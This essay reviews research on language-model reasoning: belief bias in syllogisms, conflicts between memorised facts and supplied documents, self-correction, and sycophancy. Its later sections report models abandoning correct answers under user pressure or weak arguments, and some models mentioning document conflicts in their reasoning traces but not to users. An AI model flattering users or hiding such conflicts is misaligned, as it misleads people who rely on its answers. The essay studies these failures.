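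Accuracy alone can mislead us about why a model makes mistakes. GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 fell from 38.6% on two-digit sums to 14.6% on four-digit sums. Random slips could explain this drop. If GPT-4 got each column right about 62% of the time, it would get two columns right 39% of the time and four columns right 15% of the time. The same calculation predicts 24% for three-digit sums, but GPT-4 scored 32%. A model that often carried at ten instead of nine would also do worse on longer sums. We would have to look at GPT-4's wrong answers to tell which had happened.

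On the existing evidence, no single explanation fits every task. GPT-4's better scores in common bases suggest that its grasp of addition was partly limited to practised conditions. Its success with code suggests that bad execution explains many of its failures on letter strings. In the cowboy riddle, the form of the question probably triggers a memorised answer before the word "Monday" has any effect. Poor arithmetic and a lack of knowledge are unlikely explanations, since these models can almost certainly say which day comes three days after Friday. An experimenter could check this by asking for the same calculation in plain words, and then by letting the model write a reasoning trace before it answers the riddle. An unsolved research problem has no memorised answer, but it also has no familiar version to compare the model's score with.

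People's competence has limits too. In Lewis and Mitchell's harder letter puzzles, where the second string differed from the first in one further way, people got only 36% right and GPT-4 got 27%. People also did noticeably worse on these puzzles when symbols replaced the letters. They had some idea of what "next" means, since they could apply it in simple cases, but they lost track of it when they had to handle too much at once. Some of the models' failures may have the same explanation.

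## Do models judge an argument by its logic or by whether they believe its conclusion?

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Whether the premises and conclusion are actually true is a separate matter. For example, take these two premises, adapted from Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*:

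- No addictive things are cheap.
- Some cigarettes are cheap.

If nothing cheap is addictive and some cigarettes are cheap, then some cigarettes are not addictive. This argument is valid, although hardly anyone believes its conclusion. People do believe that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but this doesn't follow from the same premises, because expensive cigarettes could be the only addictive things.

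Arguments like these, with two premises and a conclusion relating three categories, are called syllogisms. Someone who accepts the second argument and rejects the first shows *belief bias*, also called a content effect, because they judge an argument's validity by how believable its conclusion is. Believability is a superficial cue when the question is only whether the conclusion follows.

### Belief bias in people

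Evans and colleagues gave students short passages containing such premises. They told the students to assume that everything in the passage was true and asked whether a conclusion necessarily followed. The table shows how often the students said yes.

| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
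| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, validity made no difference when the conclusion was believable. The third experiment put more emphasis on saying yes only if the conclusion followed, but the bias remained.

*The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning* (Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, 1992) discusses two explanations for why logic matters more when the conclusion is unbelievable. One is that people check the logic only if they doubt the conclusion. The other is that they misunderstand logical necessity, and so perhaps accept a believable conclusion that the premises merely allow. A thesis, *An investigation into belief biases in reasoning* (1986), favours the first explanation, partly because extra instruction about logic didn't eliminate the effect. But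 failing to check can't be the whole explanation, because among Evans's students who thought aloud, even those who worked from the premises to the conclusion accepted 54% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

### The same problems for models and people

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave three kinds of problem to five models and almost 1,000 people. The models were Google's Chinchilla and three versions of PaLM 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The models chose from a fixed set of answers without writing out their reasoning. The problems were new, so the models couldn't have memorised them.

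The easiest task was completing inferences such as "If seas are smaller than puddles, then puddles are …". Models and people were nearly always right, even when the correct answer contradicted the facts.

Language models and people both did better on syllogisms when belief and logic agreed. Statistics in the preprint *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) imply that one version of PaLM 2 was right 85% of the time when they agreed and 27% of the time when they conflicted. Syllogisms that were difficult for people also tended to be difficult for models.

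The format of the question mattered. When Chinchilla had to pick the correct conclusion from a list, it did far better than chance and showed relatively little bias. It could apparently work out what followed from the premises, but often didn't use this ability when asked to judge a single argument.

### Which cards should you turn over?

The third problem was the selection task, devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show D, F, 3 and 7. You have to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other.

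- **D:** turn it over, because any number except 3 would break the rule.
- **F:** leave it, because the rule is only about cards with a D.
- **3:** leave it, because no letter on the back could break the rule.
- **7:** turn it over, because a D on the back would break the rule.

Most people choose D, but they choose 3 much more often than 7. Even academic mathematicians get fewer than half of such problems right. People do much better if the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. They check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Their success is weaker evidence of logical skill than it looks, because anyone who has seen a bar check IDs already knows the answer.

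Lampinen and colleagues required a choice of exactly two cards, so a random guess had a one in six chance of being right. People did no better than that overall, but those who took more than 80 seconds did better with realistic rules. The preprint's statistics imply that this slower group had about a 38% chance of solving a typical problem with a realistic rule and a 16% chance with an arbitrary one. For the larger PaLM 2 model, the figures were 88% and 13%.

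The model's 13% score depends on how the researchers determined its answers. They normally corrected for how likely the model was to give each answer without seeing the problem. When they took its most likely answer without this correction, it scored above 75% even with arbitrary rules.

Models also did well with unfamiliar rules such as "If they are doctors, then they must have a parachute". But they did little better than chance when a rule conflicted with common sense, for example by requiring skydivers to have a wetsuit when one of the cards showed a parachute.

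### Does step-by-step reasoning remove the bias?

Those models are now old, and they had no chance to reason before answering. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten newer ones with and without step-by-step reasoning. They measured the content effect (CE) from a model's accuracy, A, on the four kinds of argument:

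CE = ½ × [A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible) + A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible)]

This measure is the average accuracy when belief and logic agree minus the average when they conflict. It is 0 if the conclusion's plausibility has no effect on the verdict and 1 if the verdict depends only on plausibility. The table gives the same measure for the earlier results. The comparisons are rough because each study used different syllogisms.

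| Who answered | Accuracy when belief and logic agree | Accuracy when they conflict | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Evans's experiment 1 | 92% | 27% | 0.65 |
| People, Evans's experiment 2 | 87% | 48% | 0.39 |
| PaLM 2-M | 85% | 27% | 0.58 |
| Chinchilla | 75% | 44% | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, answering at once | 99% | 64% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | 99% | 90% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B, answering at once | 97% | 76% | 0.21 |
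| Qwen3-14B, step by step | 98% | 96% | Less than 0.02 |

The two Qwen models are open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which trained Qwen3 to write long reasoning traces. Step-by-step reasoning significantly reduced the content effect across the ten models.

*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that step-by-step answers often had the same bias as direct ones, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore plausibility. The models wrote seemingly logical steps that ended in a verdict matching the conclusion's plausibility. But they could write at most 512 tokens, and a model trained to reason at length may need more to catch a mistake.

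A related bias is holding on to an earlier conclusion after receiving evidence against it. *DERELAB* (2026) found this bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task. Extended reasoning suppressed it in Qwen3-32B.

Another approach is to have a separate program judge validity. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on this problem, describes a system in which a small Qwen model translated each syllogism into formulas and a theorem prover checked them. The prover checks only logical form, so beliefs about whether cigarettes are addictive can't bias it. But then the prover, not the language model, responds to the argument's validity.

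Bertolazzi and colleagues show that even fairly small models can nearly overcome the bias when they reason before answering. They tested no model with more than 32 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the leading commercial models.

### Validity and plausibility inside the network

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias in the models' activations. They recorded the activations just before each verdict, then subtracted the average for arguments the model called invalid from the average for those it called valid:

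validity direction = mean(called valid) − mean(called invalid)

They found a plausibility direction in the same way, from statements that the model called true or false. They then compared it with the validity direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two Qwen models in the table. The validity direction's similarity to two unrelated concepts was between −0.17 and 0.13.

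Next, they added the plausibility direction to a model's activations while it was judging validity. This often changed its verdict from "invalid" to "valid", and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. Adding or subtracting the validity direction similarly changed judgments about truth. These interventions are better evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be.

These results are not conclusive, because the method worked only in the later layers of the network, just before the answer. The directions might partly represent the similar words "valid" and "true" that the model was about to write, rather than the concepts behind them. However, models with more similar directions also tended to have larger content effects, which suggests that the overlap is related to the bias.

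The overlap doesn't fully explain the bias, because step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias without reliably reducing the overlap. Perhaps the steps the model writes before answering make the right answer clear enough that plausibility no longer changes its judgment.

Researchers can also reduce the bias by changing a model's activations directly. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) reports that this can improve accuracy too. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the difference between a model's average activations when judging validity and when judging plausibility, and added it to the model's activations. In Qwen2.5-32B, this cut the content effect from 0.35 to 0.07 but raised accuracy only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the model made almost as many mistakes as before, though they depended much less on plausibility.

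Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from the training text, where most valid arguments have true premises and therefore true conclusions. If so, models rarely encounter examples that distinguish validity from truth, just as a model trained on simple sentences rarely encounters a verb whose subject isn't the nearest noun.

### When plausibility is a good reason

Judging an argument partly by its conclusion can be reasonable. Suppose a mathematician reads a proof that 1 = 2 and can't find an error. She should still conclude that there is one, because she is more certain that 1 isn't 2 than that she would notice every error.

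Less extreme cases work the same way. Suppose she misses the error in 10% of faulty proofs and never objects to a sound one. If she initially gives a proof a 50% chance of being sound and then finds no error, she should be 91% confident in it (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1)). If the result is so surprising that she initially gives the proof a 5% chance, she should be only 34% confident after finding no error (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1)), so she has good reason to check it again.

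An implausible conclusion can also be a reason to doubt a premise. Evans and colleagues point out that a valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise. Someone who sees that the first cigarette argument is valid, but is sure that all cigarettes are addictive, should give up at least one of its premises, either that nothing addictive is cheap or that some cigarettes are cheap.

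Neither point excuses the students or the models. They were told to assume that the premises were true, so a conclusion could follow even if it was false in the real world. Evans and colleagues also made half of the believable conclusions valid and half invalid, so going by belief was no better than chance.

Outside the laboratory, rejecting an argument because its conclusion is unbelievable is easier to defend than accepting one because its conclusion is believable. If the premises are known to be true, a false conclusion proves that the argument is invalid, but a true one is only weak evidence that it is valid, since there are bad arguments for almost every truth. Yet the students' more common mistake was accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

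### Does it matter that people have the same bias?

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two ways models might have acquired the bias. They may have copied people's mistakes from the training text, or they may have learned independently to expect believable statements because most of the text they had to predict was believable. Either way, the bias models share with people is poor evidence that they reason as people do.

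This bias is also poor evidence that models don't respond to reasons, since people have the same bias and we don't conclude that they never respond to reasons. Better evidence is how much validity changes the verdict when plausibility stays the same. When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, it accepted 100% of the valid arguments with plausible conclusions but only 32.5% of the invalid ones, a difference of 67.5 percentage points. With implausible conclusions, the difference was 59 points. Qwen was biased, but it responded to validity at least as well as the students in Evans's second experiment, whose corresponding differences were 20 and 49 points.

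PaLM 2-M also had a human-like bias. Plausible conclusions raised its acceptance rate by 58 percentage points. It accepted valid arguments only about 12 points more often than invalid ones, and with 96 arguments, that difference could easily be due to chance. These results are good evidence that the model hardly responded to validity, at least when it had to answer immediately.

A better test would ask the model both whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises and whether to believe that conclusion. The conclusion's plausibility should affect only the second answer. A model that ignored plausibility in both answers would have no belief bias, but it might also be persuaded by a supposed proof that 1 = 2.

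## What does a model believe when a document contradicts what it memorised?

Outside belief bias experiments, prior knowledge should affect how we respond to new information. Suppose a model learned in training that a bridge opened in 1932, and a user gives it a document that says 1934. This is a *knowledge conflict*, a disagreement between the prompt and what the model memorised. Many products create such conflicts by adding search results from the web or a company's files to the prompt.

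To respond to the evidence, a model has to take into account both how confident it was in its memorised answer and how reliable the document is. If it always followed the document, it would repeat any misprints and lies, while if it relied only on memory, it could never learn about events after its training, such as the appointment of a new prime minister.

### How much should one document count?

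Suppose that 1932 and 1934 are the only possible years, and that the model starts with a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.9 in 1932 and 0.1 in 1934. If D is the fact that the document says 1934, Bayes' rule gives the model's new credence:

P(1934 | D) = P(D | 1934) × P(1934) ÷ [P(D | 1934) × P(1934) + P(D | 1932) × P(1932)]

A careless travel blog might have a 40% chance of saying 1934 if that is the right year and a 10% chance if the right year is 1932, which makes D four times more likely if the claim is true. The new credence in 1934 is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.09), or about 0.31, so the model should still answer 1932, but less confidently. For the bridge authority's records, the chances might be 95% and 1.9%, which makes D fifty times more likely if the claim is true. The credence in 1934 then rises to about 0.85, and the model should change its answer.

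| Credence in 1934 before reading | After a document 4 times likelier if 1934 is right | After a document 50 times likelier if 1934 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.97 |

The same document can rightly change an answer the model is unsure of while leaving a confident answer unchanged. An experimenter who compares only final answers would also miss the blog's effect, because the model should answer 1932 both before and after reading it.

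Two blogs would be 16 times more likely to make the claim independently if it were true than if it were false, which would raise the credence in 1934 to 0.64. But if the second blog copied the first, it adds no evidence, and the credence should stay at 0.31.

### Swapping a name

To build a knowledge conflict, experimenters find out what a model answers unaided and then supply a document that says otherwise. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, did this by swapping names. They took a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", and asked whom the US fought in the First World War. They measured how often a model stuck to its memory:

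memorisation ratio = memorised answers ÷ (memorised answers + answers from the document)

The researchers trained T5, an early Google model, to answer questions from a passage. The share of its answers that matched the document rarely exceeded half. On questions it had seen in training, the memorisation ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest version to at least 50% for the largest.

Longpre and colleagues treated this as a fault, because they wanted the model to follow the passage. They largely fixed it by adding altered passages to the training data, which cut the ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy also rose from 32.9% to 40% on unaltered passages whose answers the model hadn't seen in training. Following the passage is useful if the documents are trustworthy, but the new training rewarded the model for accepting Taiwan as readily as Germany, so it taught the model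 to defer to documents without weighing them.

### Writing a convincing false document

Swapping a name often leaves other clues in place. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, give the example of a passage saying that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.". That looks stubborn, but the passage is hardly credible, so ignoring it may be the right response. They therefore built more coherent conflicts in four steps:

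1. They asked a model a question, such as who the chief scientist of Google DeepMind is, and had it write down its answer (Demis Hassabis) and some supporting background.
2. They chose a rival answer (Jeff Dean) and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it.
3. They used another program to check that each passage really supported its answer.
4. They showed the model its own background passage and dropped the question if its answer changed, since its belief was then probably not firm.

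Models usually accepted the new passages. When GPT-4 was given two documents that both contradicted its memory, its memorisation ratio on questions about people, places and works was 8.9%. When it was given one document that contradicted its memory and one that supported it, the ratio was 65.4%.

Xie and colleagues call this second result confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. But Bayes' rule suggests that the behaviour may be reasonable. If two documents on opposite sides are equally strong, they cancel out, so a model that initially gave the memorised answer a higher probability should keep it every time. On that assumption, GPT-4 kept its answers too rarely. The models also kept their memorised answers more often on questions about popular subjects. This could be reasonable too, because a model was probably trained on more text about those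 subjects and is more likely to be right about them.

The order of the documents is harder to defend as a reason. With one document on each side, Llama2-7B's memorisation ratio was 33.3% when the document supporting its memory came first and 82.8% when it came second. GPT-4's ratio hardly changed (60.9% and 62.7%).

Irrelevant documents also had a large effect, although they should have left the models as confident as before. After reading one, Llama2-7B gave an irrelevant answer 92.4% of the time to questions it had previously answered from memory. ChatGPT did so 18.2% of the time and usually said it was uncertain.

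### Small errors and absurd ones

If the document in a test is always wrong, a model can score well by ignoring documents. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, avoided this by including cases where the model was wrong and the document was right. They wrote 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, news and sports records, and altered the answers in the documents by varying amounts. The table shows how often some of the models adopted the document's answer.

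| Model | When only its memory was right | When only the document was right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% | 59 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% | 37 points |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% | 30 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% | 22 points |

The last column is the most informative, because a model that always followed the document or never followed it would score 0 there. All four models could tell good documents from bad ones to some extent, and Claude Opus was much better at this than the rest.

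The models seem to have taken into account two things that matter under Bayes' rule. They were less likely to adopt a document's claim the further it was from their own answer. When asked where someone was born, GPT-4o abandoned its own answer for "Sevastopol" but not for "Simpsonsopolis". When its own answer for a drug's maximum daily dose was 20 mg, it accepted both the correct 30 mg and a false 45 mg, but rejected 300 mg. Models were also less likely to adopt a document's claim when they had given their original answer a high probability.

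This is good evidence that models weighed the document's claim against their memory. But Wu and colleagues changed the documents' claims without changing their sources. An experimenter has to keep the claim the same and change the source to learn whether a model is sensitive to the source's quality.

### Do models consider the source?

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied disputed questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed models pairs of real web passages on opposite sides and measured each passage's win rate, meaning how often the model gave the answer it supported. They then edited the passages to see what raised their win rates. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral usually had no effect or a negative one. Adding "The following text is about the question" before a passage, followed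 by the question itself, raised its win rate substantially.

The added sentence is a superficial cue because it gives no evidence about whether the passage is right. The models' indifference to references is less clearly a fault, since anyone can add references to a bad article. Wan and colleagues also left out web addresses, publication dates and page headings, so the models had little information about who had written each passage.

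In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with various kinds of evidence and asked for both an answer and the probability that the answer was right. The table shows GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions.

| Evidence with the question | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73% |
| A passage supporting the right answer | 98.6% | 91.5% |
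| The same passage plus contradictions of about half its sentences | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| A passage contradicting the right answer | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| A passage about a different question | 86.1% | 70% |

Good evidence made GPT-4o more confident and more accurate, as it should. But a passage about something else lowered its confidence slightly more than a passage that contradicted the right answer. Perhaps GPT-4o treated the off-topic passage as relevant, and so counted the absence of its answer as evidence against that answer. Passages from a completely different field had less effect, which fits this explanation, since they are easier to dismiss as irrelevant.

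These averages are a poor test of whether contrary evidence weakens a belief, because the stated confidence is in whatever answer the model finally gives. If a model switches from one answer at 90% confidence to the opposite answer at 88%, its average confidence hardly changes. Something like this may have happened when GPT-3.5 was given faulty solutions to maths problems. Its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%, while its stated confidence rose from 74% to 93.1%.

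Kim and colleagues also varied the source. One version of a passage cited a reputable authority and another cited an anonymous post or a private individual, and both contained the right answer. Other pairs differed in detail, recency or experimental support. Overall, models stated higher confidence after the stronger evidence. However, the probabilities they assigned to the words of their answers did not rise, and the reputable source sometimes made the models less accurate. Since neither source contradicted the right answer, the experiment doesn't show whether a better source would make a model more likely to believe a document that contradicts what it memorised.

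### Newer models and plausible errors

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models. They selected 86 questions on health, psychology and economics that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, another model wrote a document supporting a plausible wrong answer, in the style of a social media post, an encyclopedia article or a scientific article.

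In the multiple-choice test, which used documents in the encyclopedia style, the models usually chose the document's answer. This may have been rational, since encyclopedias are usually reliable. A model that is 80% sure of its memorised answer should change its mind if the article is more than four times as likely to make its claim when the claim is true as when it is false. It is harder to excuse the fact that only about a third of the responses mentioned the disagreement, which a user would surely want to know about. Gemini and the two open models noted the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning traces than in their explanations to users.

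Luo and colleagues then asked the models to use the documents in realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet. The models flagged almost all the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible. A model that compares a claim with what it knows would behave this way, but the plausibility ratings came from the models themselves, so the result may show only that they flag whatever they recognise as false.

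The document's style made much less difference. Claude Sonnet 5 did the task less often when the document was more formal, while the other models did it about equally often with every style. Luo and colleagues think a cautious model should comply less when a false document looks authoritative, because readers are more likely to believe it. But a scientific article is normally better evidence than a social media post, so a model should also be more inclined to believe the article. These aims are compatible if a model can give a source's claim more weight and still warn the user about the conflict.

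The formal documents were also more detailed, so Sonnet may have been reacting to the details rather than the apparent source. Luo and colleagues describe a cleaner test from earlier in 2026, in which Hongjian Zhou and colleagues presented false medical claims either as official guidelines or as someone's own assertion. The attribution changed how often the claims misled models, so newer models seem to respond to a claim's stated source. But there is still little evidence on whether they give each source about as much weight as its reliability warrants.

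### Reporting a claim and believing it

A pupil who reads the altered passage in a comprehension test may answer "Taiwan" without believing that the US fought Taiwan. The teacher's instruction to answer from the passage is a reason for action (writing "Taiwan"), but it isn't a reason for belief, because it isn't evidence that the US fought Taiwan.

Many of these experiments gave models a reason to repeat the document's claim whether or not they believed it. Wan and colleagues told models to use only the information in the text. Xie and colleagues told them to answer from the evidence, and Longpre and colleagues had trained T5 to do so. A model that adopts the document's claim under such instructions may have changed its view, or it may only be doing what it was told. Likewise, a model that points out the conflict but still gives the document's answer, as Gemini and Qwen sometimes did in Luo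 and colleagues' experiments, may have concluded that the user wanted that answer.

An experimenter could separate the two by asking, in different conversations, what the document says about the bridge and when the bridge really opened. The source's reliability should affect only the second answer. She could also tell the model that it will win points only if its answer is true, and see whether it still says 1934. (A user who simply insists on 1934 also contradicts the model's memory, but adds social pressure.)

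### Do the norms of rationality apply to models at all?

Calling a model irrational for trusting the wrong document assumes that it ought to be rational. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) call a toaster *arational* rather than irrational, because no norms of rationality apply to it. They ask whether language models are like the toaster or like a person, who is irrational if she holds contradictory beliefs.

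Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether a model has beliefs depends on what its internal states are supposed to do. A false belief is defective in a way that falsely imagining you are a head chef is not. The internal states of a model fresh from pretraining are supposed to help it predict text, so a false representation that does this well is not defective. They conclude that such a model has no beliefs, even if it represents the world. If developers train the model further to be truthful, its states are then supposed to be true and can count as beliefs.

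The same distinction determines whether a model's beliefs should be consistent. A model meant to have true beliefs should avoid contradictions because the world contains none, but a model meant only to imitate internet text has no reason to avoid them, because that text contradicts itself.

To extend this to degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in a claim by how it would answer the question "Is it the case that …?":

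credence = P(assent) ÷ [P(assent) + P(dissent)]

Assent includes "yes", "sure" and similar replies. If a model has a 63% chance of assenting, a 7% chance of dissenting and a 30% chance of saying something else, its credence is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.07), or 0.9.

They then use an argument by the philosopher James Joyce that credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that it rained and 0.5 that it didn't, which add up to more than 1. We measure its inaccuracy by giving each claim a value of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, then adding up the squared differences between these values and the credences. If it rained, the inaccuracy is 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34, and if it didn't, it is 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would be more accurate either way, at 0.32 and 0.72. A model that aims at the truth therefore has a reason to prefer credences that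 add up to 1.

A model that contradicts itself may have failed to be rational, or it may have successfully learned from contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest testing which explanation is right by training models on text whose consistency experimenters can control.

They don't think Bayes' rule applies to current models. They argue that people get evidence by perceiving the world or learning from others, but that it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. Developers can change a model's beliefs by retraining it or editing its weights, but the model is not then responding to reasons itself.

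They are right about retraining, but they don't discuss documents in the prompt. If people can get evidence from what others tell them, it's natural to think a model can get evidence from a document it reads. The objection that a document doesn't change the weights is no stronger here than in Gottlieb and colleagues' argument about chatting.

Their definition of credence would even allow a test for Bayesian updating. An experimenter could measure a model's credence that the bridge opened in 1934 with no document, with the blog, and with the authority's records. She could separately ask the model how often each source is wrong, and use its answers to calculate what its credence should become. If the credence went from 0.1 with no document to about 0.31 with the blog and 0.85 with the records, the model would be giving each source the weight its own estimates support. If it went to 0.85 with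 either, the model would be responding to the claim but not to the source.

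## Do models change their answers for good reasons when challenged?

A user can contradict a model without giving it a document, or any evidence at all. Suppose a model claims that a short computer program will print 12, and the user objects. How the model should react depends on the objection:

- "Please check that again" gives no reason to think that 12 is wrong. The model should work through the program again and change its answer only if it finds a mistake.
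- "I really don't think that's right" is social pressure. It is evidence against 12 only to the extent that the user tends to be right about such things.
- "The loop stops one step earlier than you think" is a counterargument, and "I ran it and it printed 11" reports a test result. The model can check the argument, and the test should normally settle the matter.

### What a second look does to accuracy

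Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Asked to check them all, it repairs 6 of the 20 wrong answers but spoils 12 of the 80 right ones, which leaves 74. It was twice as likely to repair a wrong answer (30%) as to spoil a right one (15%), but it had four times as many right answers to spoil. In general:

accuracy after checking = a + r × (1 − a) − s × a

Here a is the accuracy before checking, r is the share of wrong answers that checking corrects, and s is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Checking raises accuracy only if r/s is greater than a/(1 − a), which is 4 for this model, which starts at 80%, and 19 for one that starts at 95%. A model can therefore lose accuracy by checking even if it has some ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

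Early studies reported that models improved when they reviewed their own reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) objected that some of these studies had used the correct answer to decide when to stop. The model reviewed an answer only if it was wrong, so it could never change a right answer to a wrong one. The table shows the results with and without using the correct answers in this way.

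| Model and questions | First answer | Up to two reviews, stopping once correct | Two reviews without this help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Learning that an answer is wrong helps a model on a multiple-choice test, even if it then guesses at random. The common-sense questions have five options, so two different guesses among the other four would fix half of the model's mistakes on average. That would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

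Huang and colleagues think the request itself could have pushed GPT-3.5 towards another option, which may partly explain its fall to 41.8%. When they told GPT-4 Turbo that its answer might be correct or incorrect, its accuracy on 200 maths problems fell only from 91.5% to 90%, which could be chance. But with the same wording, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 62% to 36.5%.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues showed in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that training can fix much of this problem. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt each maths problem twice, without telling it whether its first attempt was right. They rewarded correct answers and gave a bonus for improving on the first attempt.

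| Gemini 1.5 Flash | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | about 10% | 30% |
| After training | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2% |

Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. A model could achieve that by never changing its answers, and one version that Kumar and colleagues trained on examples of good revisions did this, scoring 55% on both attempts. The model in the table did better because it also corrected some of its mistakes.

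Newer models vary widely in how they respond to challenges. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, challenged eleven commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. On arithmetic problems, one model redid the working and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without writing out any steps. Nine of the eleven ran without visible reasoning, so the study is weak evidence about models that write out long reasoning before answering. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. These models may be better at spotting bad arguments, or they may just be less likely to change their answers, whatever the argument.

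### Pressure without an argument

Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model agrees with the user instead of answering accurately. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. After each answer, the researchers replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also often changed right answers to wrong ones. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure". Even this reduced accuracy by up to 27%, and Llama 2 was affected most.

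Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for a training dataset. Whether a reply matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred, so training on such preferences probably encourages sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only been pretrained rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every model with later training sometimes did, which is further evidence that later training is responsible.

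When the objection named an alternative, most of these later models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones, which is hard to defend by Bayes' rule. Huang and Zhang found a more reasonable pattern in commercial models. They measured how firmly a model held an answer by asking it the same question many times. The effect of pressure was about 40 percentage points larger when those answers were almost evenly split than when they all agreed.

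Their study also shows that "pressure" covers at least two things, since a user can state the opposite opinion or dispute the model's answer without giving an opinion. They used 240 short moral cases and replayed each conversation with and without one such line. The table shows how much each kind of line raised the share of changed answers.

| Model | Fairly confident opposite opinion | Mild dispute |
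|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 points | 21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |

Across the models, susceptibility to opinions was almost unrelated to susceptibility to disputes. GPT-5 mini would have looked steady in a test that used only "Are you sure?"

### Good arguments and bad ones

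A model that resists pressure may still change its answer in response to a bad argument. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Each model then answered the question in a new conversation. If it answered correctly, it received one of its own arguments for a wrong option, with no sign that a user disagreed.

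Llama-3.1-8B gave up its correct answer 97.3% of the time when challenged with an argument, compared with 23.4% for GPT-5.1 and 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B. Making the argument longer had little effect on average. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself raised the rate by an average of 7 percentage points. A model's earlier reasoning is some evidence if the model is usually right, but here each model had just answered the question correctly without the argument.

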